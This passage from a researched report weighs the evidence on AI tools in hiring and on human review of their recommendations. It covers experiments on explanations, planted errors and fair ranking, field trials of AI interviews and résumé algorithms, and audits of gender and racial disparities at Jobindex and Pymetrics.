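Written reasons may do more harm than charts. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and others also saw written reasons for the recommendation. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding written reasons made evaluators follow the AI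 more often, including when it was wrong, and their decisions were no better than without AI. The evaluators judged projects rather than job applicants, but sourcing agents similarly give recruiters a recommendation and written reasons for it.

Reviewers may not read explanations that they have to open. Recruiting News Network reports a lending experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which an explanation could have shown participants whether race or gender had influenced the AI. They were most likely to skip it when their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying the loans. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly might also skip explanations.

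A different kind of explanation describes the tool's overall bias, which reviewers can't see from a single case. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that such explanations led non-experts to make fairer decisions about whether to grant prisoners parole. Gaudeul and colleagues found that reviewers followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, so they may need such help.

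Confidence scores could help by showing reviewers which recommendations to check. In the earlier example, the tool makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and the recruiter overrides 60% of its wrong recommendations and 20% of its right ones. Suppose the tool marks 200 recommendations as uncertain, including 80 of its mistakes. If the recruiter reviews only those 200, they correct 48 mistakes and introduce 24, which raises accuracy from 85% to 87.4%. Reviewing all 1,000 would lower accuracy to 77% and take five times as long.

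The benefit disappears if the tool is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Even good confidence scores may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that such scores helped people judge when to trust an AI's predictions of income, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The participants knew little that the AI didn't, so knowing when it was unsure did not help them find the right answer.

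### Reasons for agreeing, and planted errors

If a system asks for a reason only when a reviewer overrides it, agreeing takes less work than overriding. Asking for a reason either way removes this difference and may make reviewers look for evidence. The closest test in hiring is *Check the box!*. Its 93 participants, most of them psychology students, used a dashboard to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors per job, with the dashboard overrating two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrating one whose academic title it did not recognise.

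Before starting, one group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. They did not check the applicants' details significantly more than the control group, and they chose no better. For the first job, they picked an average of 4.16 of the five right applicants, compared with 4.10 in the control group. But participants never had to write a reason before accepting a recommendation, so the study did not test a prompt at that point. Reviewers could also answer such a prompt with just "good fit". Asking them to cite a fact from the CV would make this harder, but would add perhaps half a minute per candidate.

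Another group read that similar systems had made errors. For the first job, these participants opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group. They rated their own choices more highly but did not choose significantly better applicants. The control group was already picking more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement.

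Employers can also plant errors to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and recording whether screeners notice. An employer could add fictional applicants with recommendations it knows to be wrong, then count how many the reviewer overrides. It could also add fictional applicants with correct recommendations to see how often the reviewer rejects good advice. The results would estimate the two rates that determine whether review improves accuracy. Employers can rarely calculate these rates from real applicants.

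These estimates require a fair number of cases. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an observed rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. At a minute per CV, 20 cases take 20 minutes, which an employer could spread over several vacancies. The employer would also have to remove the fictional applicants before they took interview places from real ones.

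The design of a planted case determines what it measures. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants chose the unqualified fifth candidate in 345 of 2,300 scenarios, or 15%. Since the AI never recommended that candidate, this measured how carefully people read the CVs, not how well they resisted bad advice. A reviewer who catches a missing qualification may also still miss racial bias. *Check the box!* cites experiments on simulated process control in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less later. Regular planted errors might also make recruiters rely less on a tool, but they could teach them to distrust a good one.

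### Limits on caseload

A recruiter with two hours to review 400 CVs has 18 seconds for each. With a limit of 120 CVs, the recruiter has a minute for each, but the employer must then pay for more reviewers or leave more CVs unread.

The evidence that more time improves decisions is weak. When Cecil and colleagues removed the 60-second limit, participants given wrong advice made the right decision 62% of the time, compared with 61% in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used separate samples, so this comparison is rough. In *Check the box!*, people who opened more detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49, but this may be because conscientious people both read more and choose better.

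Neither experiment varied the number of applicants, and 16 CVs are too few to tire anyone much. A caseload limit might matter more for a recruiter on their 300th CV of the day. Until someone tests this in hiring, the argument for a limit is that reviewers need enough time to read each CV, and 18 seconds is probably too little.

### Letting reviewers adjust the tool

People may reject a good tool because it gives them no control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict students' test scores, using either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. Participants were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only by a couple of percentile points. This made their predictions more accurate, because the model predicted better than they did and small adjustments could add little error.

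The closest test in hiring is the experiment by Neumann and colleagues, in which setting the formula's weights in advance worked better than adjusting its predictions. Reviewers also need to set the weights only once per job, whereas they have to adjust predictions for every applicant.

A tight limit on adjustments can prevent recruiters from correcting large errors. If the payroll recruiter learns that an applicant has only checked timesheets, moving the score by two points will not keep that person off the shortlist. The employer could allow larger changes when the recruiter can name a fact the tool did not have, and small ones otherwise. Limits also restrict how far people can correct bias. The participants who adjusted scores in the German experiment closed about four points of a ten-point gap, and a two-point limit would have prevented much of that.

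### Balanced slates and fair rankings

An employer can also change who appears on the slate, which takes no extra time for the reviewer. Suppose a recruiter contacts 40% of the women and 60% of the men they see. From a slate of 30 women and 70 men, they contact 12 women and 42 men, so 22% of those contacted are women. From a slate of 50 women and 50 men, they contact 20 women and 30 men, so the share of women rises to 40%, even though the recruiter still favours men as much as before.

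Across experiments, the effect of changing how people review candidates depends on the reviewer. Kaya and Bogers describe 2019 work in which Peng and colleagues balanced slates of candidates for gender before people assessed them. The balancing reduced gender bias in some professions but not in those where people had strong preferences.

Fair ranking keeps the same candidates but moves some of them up the list, on the assumption that recruiters give most attention to those at the top. In a simulation of hiring on a freelance platform, Sühr and colleagues (2021) found that fair ranking generally increased the selection of under-represented candidates, though the effect varied with the job and the candidates' profiles. A later test, *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), casts more doubt on the assumption. Online participants shortlisted one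 or three people from lists of 10 or 20, for jobs ranging from driver to paediatric nurse. The candidates' names, employers and education suggested European or non-European origins.

Fabris and colleagues measured visibility with a formula that assumes attention falls steadily down the list. They also measured the gap in shortlisting rates as a share of the higher rate. When European candidates have the higher rate, this gap is 1 minus the selection-rate ratio, so a ratio of 0.80 gives a gap of 0.20. They found that equal visibility did not necessarily lead to equal shortlisting. One reason may be that attention depends on the task. A recruiter who reads all ten profiles before choosing will see a candidate whether they are listed second or eighth, and can still prefer familiar names.

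### Sampling candidates below the cut-off

None of these changes helps a reviewer find good candidates whom the tool has left off the slate. An employer can look for them by having someone read a random sample of the profiles below the cut-off.

If 5% of the unseen profiles are well qualified, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one well-qualified person, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. Reading the sample takes about an hour at a minute per profile. An employer could spread the sample over ten similar vacancies, at about six profiles each, but would then learn about those vacancies as a group and not about any one of them.

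A sample of 59 is good for detecting a common fault. If it contains several people who are better than those on the slate, the employer should lower the cut-off or correct the criteria. Finding nobody is less informative, because it is still quite possible that nearly 250 of 5,000 unseen profiles are well qualified. If only 50 are (1%), the sample will include none of them more than half the time.

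The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every well-qualified person. If they recognise only 60%, a true rate of 5% looks like 3%, and the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 83%. Restoring it to 95% takes 99 profiles. A reader who knows that the tool rejected everyone in the sample may also judge them more harshly, so it is better to mix these profiles with others from the slate and hide the scores.

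A sample this small can't measure bias. If 5% of the profiles belong to well-qualified people, it will contain about three of them, too few to compare groups. If 6% of the women below the cut-off were well qualified but only 4% of the men, that would suggest the tool is stricter with women. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 1,900 profiles from each group.

Sampling is even harder when AI sources candidates. If 90 of the 180,000 people in a CV database suit the payroll job, a random sample of 59 has only a 3% chance of including one, and the employer would need to sample about 6,000 profiles for a 95% chance. The employer can do better by loosening one requirement at a time and sampling the people each change adds. This shows whether that requirement excludes good candidates, but it misses anyone who falls outside all the revised searches or isn't in the database.

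### One procedure and the support for each part

These parts can fit into the two hours the recruiter has for 400 payroll applicants. Before anyone opens a CV, the recruiter and hiring manager agree on the criteria and how much each counts. The tool ranks the applicants. Software then mixes the top 30 with 59 drawn at random from the rest and two fictional applicants, and shows the recruiter all 91 in random order without scores. The recruiter scores each CV against the criteria, which takes about an hour and a half at a minute each.

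The recruiter sees the AI's recommendations only after scoring the applicants. The recommendations come with the evidence for each criterion but no written argument. The recruiter spends the last half hour on cases where the scores and recommendations disagree, and overrides the tool only if they can name a fact that it lacked or misread. The recommendations for the two fictional applicants are deliberately wrong, one positive and one negative. Because the recruiter scored these applicants first, the employer can tell whether a missed error came from careless reading or from deferring to the AI. After ten vacancies, the employer has 20 planted errors to analyse. Every few months, it also compares selection rates across all vacancies and shows reviewers any bias in the tool's recommendations.

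No experiment has tested the whole procedure, and its parts have very different support.

| Part | Support |
|---|---|
| Setting criteria and weights in advance | Strong. Many studies of personnel selection favour fixed rules over overall impressions. |
| Scoring before seeing the advice | Mixed outside hiring. In hiring, Langer and colleagues found more satisfaction but no gain in accuracy. |
| Showing evidence without a written argument | Moderate for leaving out the argument, based on one experiment outside hiring. Charts did not help reviewers catch errors in CV screening. |
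| Naming a fact for each override | Weak. It follows from the theory of when overrides help, but the rule itself is untested. |
| Planting errors | Good as a measurement if there are enough cases. Its effect on recruiters' later decisions is unknown. |
| Sampling below the cut-off | The probabilities are certain if the sample is random and the reader recognises good candidates. Its effect on who gets hired is untested. |
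| Showing reviewers the tool's overall bias | Promising but weak, based on one experiment about parole. |

The procedure leaves out balanced slates because their effect varies so much between jobs. An employer could add them where its own records show that the slate, not the reviewer, is the main source of a gap.

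## Randomised trials in real hiring

Several companies have let researchers randomise part of their real hiring, whereas most of the experiments so far involved no actual hires. In these company trials, researchers can see who received an offer, who turned up for work and who stayed. AI took over a step from people in some of the trials, and in others it only changed what people saw before deciding.

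### AI interviews for call-centre jobs

The largest trial is the one mentioned at the start, of AI interviews for customer service jobs. Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) ran it with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

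The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. The trial randomised who conducted the interview, but in every group a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

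| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still in the job a month later. Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

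There is little sign that the additional employees were worse, as they should have been if recruiters had simply been more lenient towards people they had not met. Of those who started work, 82% were still there after a month in both groups (626 of 763 with human interviewers, 2,172 of 2,653 with AI). The AI group's higher retention therefore came from more people starting. Chicago Booth's summary reports that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

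A month is a short time to judge an employee, even in an industry where up to 60% of workers leave each year. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

The firm also surveyed applicants, but only 14% of those who received the survey completed it. Of these respondents, 3.30% of the AI group (62 people) said the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of the human group (22 people; p = 0.02). The answers describe how applicants felt about the interview and do not show whether equally able men and women were equally likely to receive an offer.

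In the third group, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI, and they had lower average test scores than those who picked a recruiter. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a follow-up with the same firm, reports that offering a choice benefits employers and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones.

Jabarian and Henkel registered the trial in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis. In August 2025, after the trial had ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the firm's chief AI economist.

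### What recruiters did with the AI's interviews

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. In the 2026 version they emphasise that the AI interviewed applicants more consistently while still responding to what each person said. This fits older research on personnel selection, in which inconsistency was a large part of why human judgement was less accurate than formulas.

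The transcripts suggest another explanation, which could also be true. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7% of its interviews. Using the AI to interview therefore also removed some human decisions, because a recruiter who would have ended the interview after three minutes instead received a longer one to review. Some of the additional offers may have gone to people whom a recruiter would have rejected too soon. The trial cannot separate this effect from that of better questions.

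Applicants refused to talk to the AI in 5% of its interviews, and the AI broke down in 7%. The gains in offers and job starts already account for these failures.

Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre in person, recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher scores than their own, an average of 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90, but relied on those scores less. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about nine percentage points after a recruiter's own interview. After an AI interview, it raised the chance by between four and five points, and recruiters gave more weight to the language test. Adjusting for other differences narrows the gap, to ten points for recruiters' interviews and seven for the AI's. The trial does not show whether recruiters were sensible to discount interviews they had not conducted or whether they wasted some of the information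 the AI collected.

Recruiters also took longer to reach a decision when the AI had done the interview. Among people hired remotely, the median time from first contact to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The AI reached applicants slightly sooner, but the whole process took a median of 22 days instead of 19, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). Methnani and colleagues' warning that people in the loop create bottlenecks seems to apply here, though a firm could presumably fix this by moving recruiters from interviewing to reviewing.

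### Thirty-five finalists from each pipeline

The next trial used a longer AI interview and a more demanding job. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) worked with micro1, the recruitment platform that developed the AI interviewer. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1. The platform advertised a job for a junior front-end engineer, who builds the visible parts of websites, and 34,493 people applied.

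The researchers randomly assigned 8,957 applicants to the usual process, in which recruiters saw a résumé and an automated score for how well it matched the job. They assigned the other 25,536 to a process that began with an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes, including a short coding task. Recruiters in this group saw the same résumé information plus the AI's report, which rated each required skill, so the AI interview supplemented résumé screening. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Hiring managers then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from, and passed or failed each one.

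Nineteen finalists from the AI process passed (54%), compared with 12 from the usual process (34%). The 20-point difference is large, but it amounts to seven people. If the two processes were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 15% of the time. Adjusting for résumé scores, age and gender raises the estimated difference to 26 points and lowers that probability to about 3% (p = 0.03). With only 70 finalists, either estimate could be far from the true effect.

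Dropout makes the gap harder to interpret. Only a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. Recruiters were free to shortlist the other 19,133, but in practice they ignored them. Random assignment had made the two groups alike when they applied, but recruiters ended up choosing from everyone in one group and, in the other, only from people who had been willing to spend half an hour or more talking to an AI.

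Those who dropped out had slightly more experience, slightly lower résumé scores and were a little more likely to be women, but all the recorded characteristics together explain less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. But five months later, 21% of applicants who had completed the AI interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had never completed it. Neither group got a job through this process, so the people who completed the interview were probably looking for work more actively. Such people may also prepare better for a final interview, which would have given the AI group a higher pass rate even if recruiters had never opened the AI's reports.

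The AI process also started with almost three times as many applicants for the same 35 places. In one simulation by Aka and colleagues, the larger pool alone produced a gap of 4.5 points, while in another, based on the actual résumé scores, it produced no gap.

The pass rate also leaves out applicants lost before the final interview. If 300 of 10,000 applicants could pass the final interview but only 75 of them complete the AI interview, the recruiter can still fill all 35 places from those 75. The pass rate could then reach 100% even though 225 good applicants were lost. This may not matter to an employer with one vacancy, but an employer that wants to hire 100 people would run out of good applicants.

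In a second experiment, Aka and colleagues advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. They randomly assigned each of the 1,108 who completed it either to a recruiter who saw the AI's report or to one who did not. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it (p = 0.03). Because both groups had completed the AI interview, willingness to do it cannot explain the gap.

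This is better evidence that the report itself helps recruiters, although the sample is still only 140 finalists. Each recruiter worked in only one of the two conditions, so part of the gap could come from differences between the recruiters.

The report probably helped by checking the skills candidates claimed to have. Of those who completed the AI interview for the front-end job, 21% had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements on whether a candidate had shown a skill. Recruiters with the report chose finalists whose résumé scores were more than five points lower on average but who had done better in the AI interview.

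The benefit is likely to be smaller for experienced candidates, whose résumés already contain more information. In the platform's past records, when a statistical model compared a junior candidate who later passed the final interview with one who failed, it ranked the successful candidate higher 62% of the time without the AI's ratings and 79% with them. For other candidates, adding the ratings raised this figure from 78% to 86%.

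Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI process for the front-end job saved recruiters 78 hours, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours in AI interviews, or roughly 53 hours for each hour saved. The outcome in both experiments was a hiring manager's opinion after an interview, and neither experiment measured how well the people hired did the job.

### AI scores and gender in technology hiring

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports an earlier pair of experiments that tested whether AI scores change how people assess women. The researchers advertised a real web developer job in the winter of 2021–22 and asked employers from the technology sector to assess the applications. They randomised whether these assessors saw scores from a commercial AI tool and whether they saw names that revealed the applicants' gender.

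Without the AI scores, assessors rated women substantially lower than men when they could see the names, and about the same when they could not. When they saw both the names and the AI scores, the gap disappeared. The advice reduced a bias that the assessors already had, whereas the laboratory experiments described earlier mostly showed biased advice making people's choices more biased. Similarly, in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a fair AI removed HR professionals' preference for women.

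The other experiment randomised whether applicants were told that AI or people would assess them. Mentioning AI narrowed the gap between men and women in completing the application. When Avery and colleagues combined the two effects, women's representation at the 90th percentile of the assessors' scores rose by 160%. The experiments measured who applied and how assessors rated them, but they do not show whether the highest scorers would have been the best web developers.

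*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with 3,296 applicants for three technology jobs in the US, randomised the form of the interview. Having to record answers without an interviewer made more than half of the applicants who would otherwise have continued drop out. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women would have been over ten percentage points higher on a shortlist based on the AI's scores than on one based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from under-represented racial minorities over seven points higher.

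The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting who would be employed a year later, and at what level. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, depended heavily on the applicant's first answer, and clustered in a narrow range. This is one of the few direct comparisons of AI and human judgement on real applicants, and it is fair because the AI and the recruiters scored the same interviews.

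But the researchers measured success by applicants' careers with any employer, as recorded on LinkedIn, and most of the 100 largest US companies use the same AI tool. If some of those employers rejected applicants because the tool scored them low, its scores would predict who got a job even if they measured ability poorly. The researchers compared AI alone with people alone, and did not test recruiters who could see the AI's scores and override them.

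### An algorithm that overruled résumé screeners

Of these trials, the one that came closest to removing human review took place before employers had large language models. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large multinational company that was hiring software engineers. Experienced screeners normally read the applications and decided whom to interview. The company trained an algorithm on its records to predict who would pass the interviews, and in randomly selected cases the algorithm's choice overrode the screener's. Employees then interviewed the candidates without knowing how they had been selected, and the company made offers as usual.

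Candidates selected only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates selected by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The algorithm selected more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without experience or a referral.

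Cowgill argues that an algorithm trained on biased decisions could do this because the screeners were inconsistent as well as biased. If they had always rejected people from little-known colleges, the company would never have found out how such people did in interviews, and the algorithm would have learned to reject them too. But different screeners, or the same screener on different days, let some of them through, and the records showed that they often did well. By the same reasoning, an algorithm should preserve a bias that people apply consistently.

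Cowgill also tested whether combining the screeners' judgement with the algorithm's would help. The combined prediction of who would pass the interviews gave nearly all the weight to the algorithm's judgement, and Cowgill found no group of candidates for whom the screeners' judgement was better. When screeners could see the algorithm's recommendation, they deferred to it. At this company, then, letting screeners overrule the algorithm would have made interview decisions worse, and showing them its advice would have taken up their time and added little.

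The result comes from one job in one location, at a company willing to hire every qualified person it could find. It also covers only the first decision, whom to interview. Employees still interviewed everyone selected, so if the algorithm chose an unsuitable person, the company would probably just waste an interview. If an algorithm made the final offer, no employee would check its choice before the company hired the person.

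### Why these trials do not show the value of human decisions

| Trial | What the researchers randomised | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Who conducted the interview | Every offer |
| Aka and colleagues, front-end job | Whether an AI interview came before the recruiter's review | The shortlist and the final result |
| Aka and colleagues, four jobs | Whether recruiters saw the AI's report | The shortlist and the final result |
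| Avery and colleagues, web developer job | What applicants heard about who would assess them; whether assessors saw AI scores and names | Every assessment |
| Avery and colleagues, three jobs | The form of the interview | People and AI scored the same interviews separately |
| Cowgill | Whether the algorithm overrode the screener | The interviews and offers |

A recruiter made the decision in every group of the call-centre trial, so the trial provides no evidence for the claim in Chicago Booth's summary that human judgement remains essential for now. The claim may be right, but to measure what recruiters contributed, the firm would also have needed a group in which somebody or something else decided. The table below gives the number of people per 1,000 applicants who were still employed after a month.

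| | Recruiter decides | Fixed rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Human interview | 46 | Not tested |
| AI interview | 54 | Not tested |

The trial compares the two rows, but the value of the human decision is the difference between the two columns. If a rule that combined the test and interview scores had produced 60 lasting employees from the AI's interviews, the firm would have lost six by using recruiters' decisions instead, whereas if the rule had produced 48, the firm would have gained six. The trial's results would be the same in either case.

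The gain supports having AI collect the information and people decide what to do with it. But research on personnel selection found that people are good at gathering information and poor at combining it. In the call-centre trial, AI gathered the information at least as well as recruiters did, and recruiters still combined it into a decision, which formulas have usually done better. A third arrangement, in which AI conducts the interview, a recruiter scores the answers and a fixed rule makes the decision, might do better than either, but none of these trials tested it.

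A firm of this size could test the human decision fairly quickly. After the AI interview, it would randomly assign applicants to a recruiter or to a rule that made the same number of offers. Reliably detecting a difference of eight lasting employees per 1,000 would take about 12,000 applicants in each group, and the firm received that many in roughly five weeks. It would need fewer if it randomised only the cases where the recruiter and the rule disagreed.

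The two studies closest to such a test, described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, measured applicants' opinion of the employer. A manager's review after an AI rejection improved that opinion, but this does not show that the managers corrected any wrong rejections.

People made the final hiring decision in all of these trials. None tested a sourcing agent, because all of them began with people who had already applied. The closest precedent for sourcing is a field experiment that John Horton published in 2017, in which an online labour market recommended workers to employers. According to Jabarian and Henkel, the recommendations filled more jobs and improved the matches. But those workers had already signed up to find jobs there, whereas a sourcing agent also approaches people who are not looking. No randomised trial therefore supports LinkedIn's figures for its Hiring Assistant.

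## Records from hiring systems in use

Companies' records of everyday recruiting cover many more jobs than the trials do, and some include sourcing. But nobody randomised these decisions, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference. Findings on human review seem mixed. At Jobindex, recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than the AI alone would have. In an older study of service jobs, the managers who most often overruled a hiring test hired people who left sooner.

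### Men and women in the Jobindex records

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex's recruiters completed over 27 months, starting in April 2023. Jobindex's tool produced a list of 100 candidates for every job, which recruiters were free to ignore. They used the list for 37,070 jobs (63%) and went straight to searching the CV database by hand for the other 21,695. Since September 2021, Jobindex has left names and photos out of the search snippets, so recruiters don't see them when deciding whether to open a CV.

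The study's measure is conditional demographic parity. A selection process meets this standard if, within a chosen set of candidates Q, women and men are equally likely to be selected:

P(selected | woman, Q) = P(selected | man, Q).

Kaya and Bogers report the left side divided by the right. In their main analysis, Q is every CV online that month, so the result is the ratio of women's selection rate to men's across the whole database.

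Because Q is so broad, the measure counts electricians and nurses as equally eligible for every job. A ratio below 1 may therefore mean only that Jobindex recruits for many jobs in which most qualified people are men. Comparing two ratios for the same jobs is more informative than comparing either one with 1.

| Candidates | Jobs | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's top candidates, as many as the recruiter contacted | All 58,765 | 0.699 |
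| Contacted through manual search alone | 21,695 where recruiters skipped the slate | 0.813 |
| Contacted from the slate | 37,070 where recruiters used it | 0.791 |
| Contacted through manual search after seeing the slate | The same 37,070 | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted, from the slate or the search | The same 37,070 | 0.854 |

Recruiters usually contact 15 to 25 people per job. If the database held equal numbers of women and men, 20 contacts would include about 8.2 women at a ratio of 0.699 and 9.2 at 0.854. Recruiters therefore contacted about one more woman per job than the tool would have alone. The difference between using the slate and searching only by hand is much smaller, about one woman for every four jobs.

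The best evidence for human review comes from the jobs where recruiters used the slate. For those jobs, the tool's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.854 for the people recruiters contacted. Both figures cover the same jobs and the same number of candidates, so the recruiters' choices must explain the difference.

Part of the improvement came from how recruiters chose from the slate. The ratio was 0.650 among the people whose snippets they viewed, 0.743 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention led to fairer choices and suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. Recruiters may also have found suitable women whom the tool had underrated. The tool may have learned a bias from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos, and Jobindex did not retrain it during the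 study.

The manual search contributed more. The overall ratio of 0.854 is a weighted average of 0.791 for the slate and 0.876 for the search, which implies that only about a quarter of the people contacted came from the slate. Wilson and colleagues found that people in the laboratory followed biased advice closely, but they had to choose from the five candidates they were shown, while Jobindex's recruiters could search for others. An employer that asks its recruiters only to accept or reject a sourcing agent's suggestions should expect less correction than Jobindex got.

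### How much the choice of jobs explains

Kaya and Bogers also conclude, on weaker evidence, that combining the tool with manual search produces fairer lists than manual search alone. The text of their preprint gives the difference as 0.063, but the ratios in its table, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041. The text also reports the difference between 0.876 and 0.813, which is 0.063, so somebody probably copied that number into the wrong sentence. It is unclear which of the two numbers the reported statistical significance (p < 0.05) applies to.

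A larger problem is that recruiters chose when to use the slate. Suppose the database is half women, and women make up 60% of the people contacted for office jobs and 20% of those contacted for trades, whether or not the recruiter uses the slate. If office jobs account for 65% of contacts when recruiters use the slate and 62% when they don't, the ratios are 0.85 and 0.81. These almost exactly match the Jobindex figures, even though using the slate has no effect in this example.

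The records suggest that the jobs did differ in some such way. On the jobs where recruiters used the slate, the full list of 100 had a ratio of 0.659. The average for all jobs was 0.642, which implies about 0.61 for the jobs where they skipped it. Recruiters did not influence what the tool put on these slates, so the gap of about 0.05 must come from the jobs and the candidates available for them. This gap is slightly larger than the 0.041 that Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining people and AI, and it could also explain most of the 0.063 advantage of searching after seeing the slate. The comparison with the tool alone avoids this problem because it uses the same jobs.

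When recruiters used the slate, the lists of people they contacted became more balanced over the 27 months. The tool's own slates for those jobs also became more balanced, although nobody had retrained it, so the jobs or the CVs must have changed. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the tool's strengths and weaknesses, but the change in jobs or CVs may also have affected their lists.

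Inferring people's gender is a smaller weakness. Jobindex stopped asking new users for it in September 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names, using about 600,000 names of people who had stated their gender. In tests, the method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people, and those assignments were almost always right. The main patterns also held among people who had stated their gender.

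The records do not show who got a job, or whether the people contacted were good candidates. The closest measure is the share of contacted people who replied positively. This share was very slightly higher for jobs with a higher women-to-men ratio (correlation 0.067), so there is no sign that more balanced lists lowered the share of positive replies Jobindex received.

The ratio also varied widely between occupations. To compare them, Kaya and Bogers limited Q to CVs in the same job category. Women had a ratio of 0.59 among electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where they account for 64% of the CVs. Their ratio was 1.39 among executives and board members, where men account for 75% of the CVs, and 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. Women were over-represented in 13 of the 87 categories. An employer that looked only at the average of 0.854 would miss both the occupations in which women are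 most disadvantaged and those in which men are disadvantaged.

### Racial gaps at individual positions

Averages conceal even more when many employers screen applicants with one company's tool. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All of the applications went through Pymetrics, which assesses applicants with online games, between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

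Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. The employer then decided whom to interview.

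Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Earlier research by Pymetrics found a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, since US guidelines apply the threshold to each job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's rate fell below the threshold and the gap was too large to be plausibly due to chance, after allowing for the number of positions tested. Among positions with enough data, 82 of 772 (10.6%) had adverse impact on Black applicants and 47 of 883 (5.3%) had adverse impact on Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models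 had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

In the paper, the 26% is a share of applications, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants.

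Pooled figures can hide a racial disparity within one type of job. In an invented example, 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The tool recommends 60 Black and 40 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job. Across both jobs, it recommends half of each group, so the ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 1. For the finance job alone, the ratio is 0.67. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, described roughly this pattern to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

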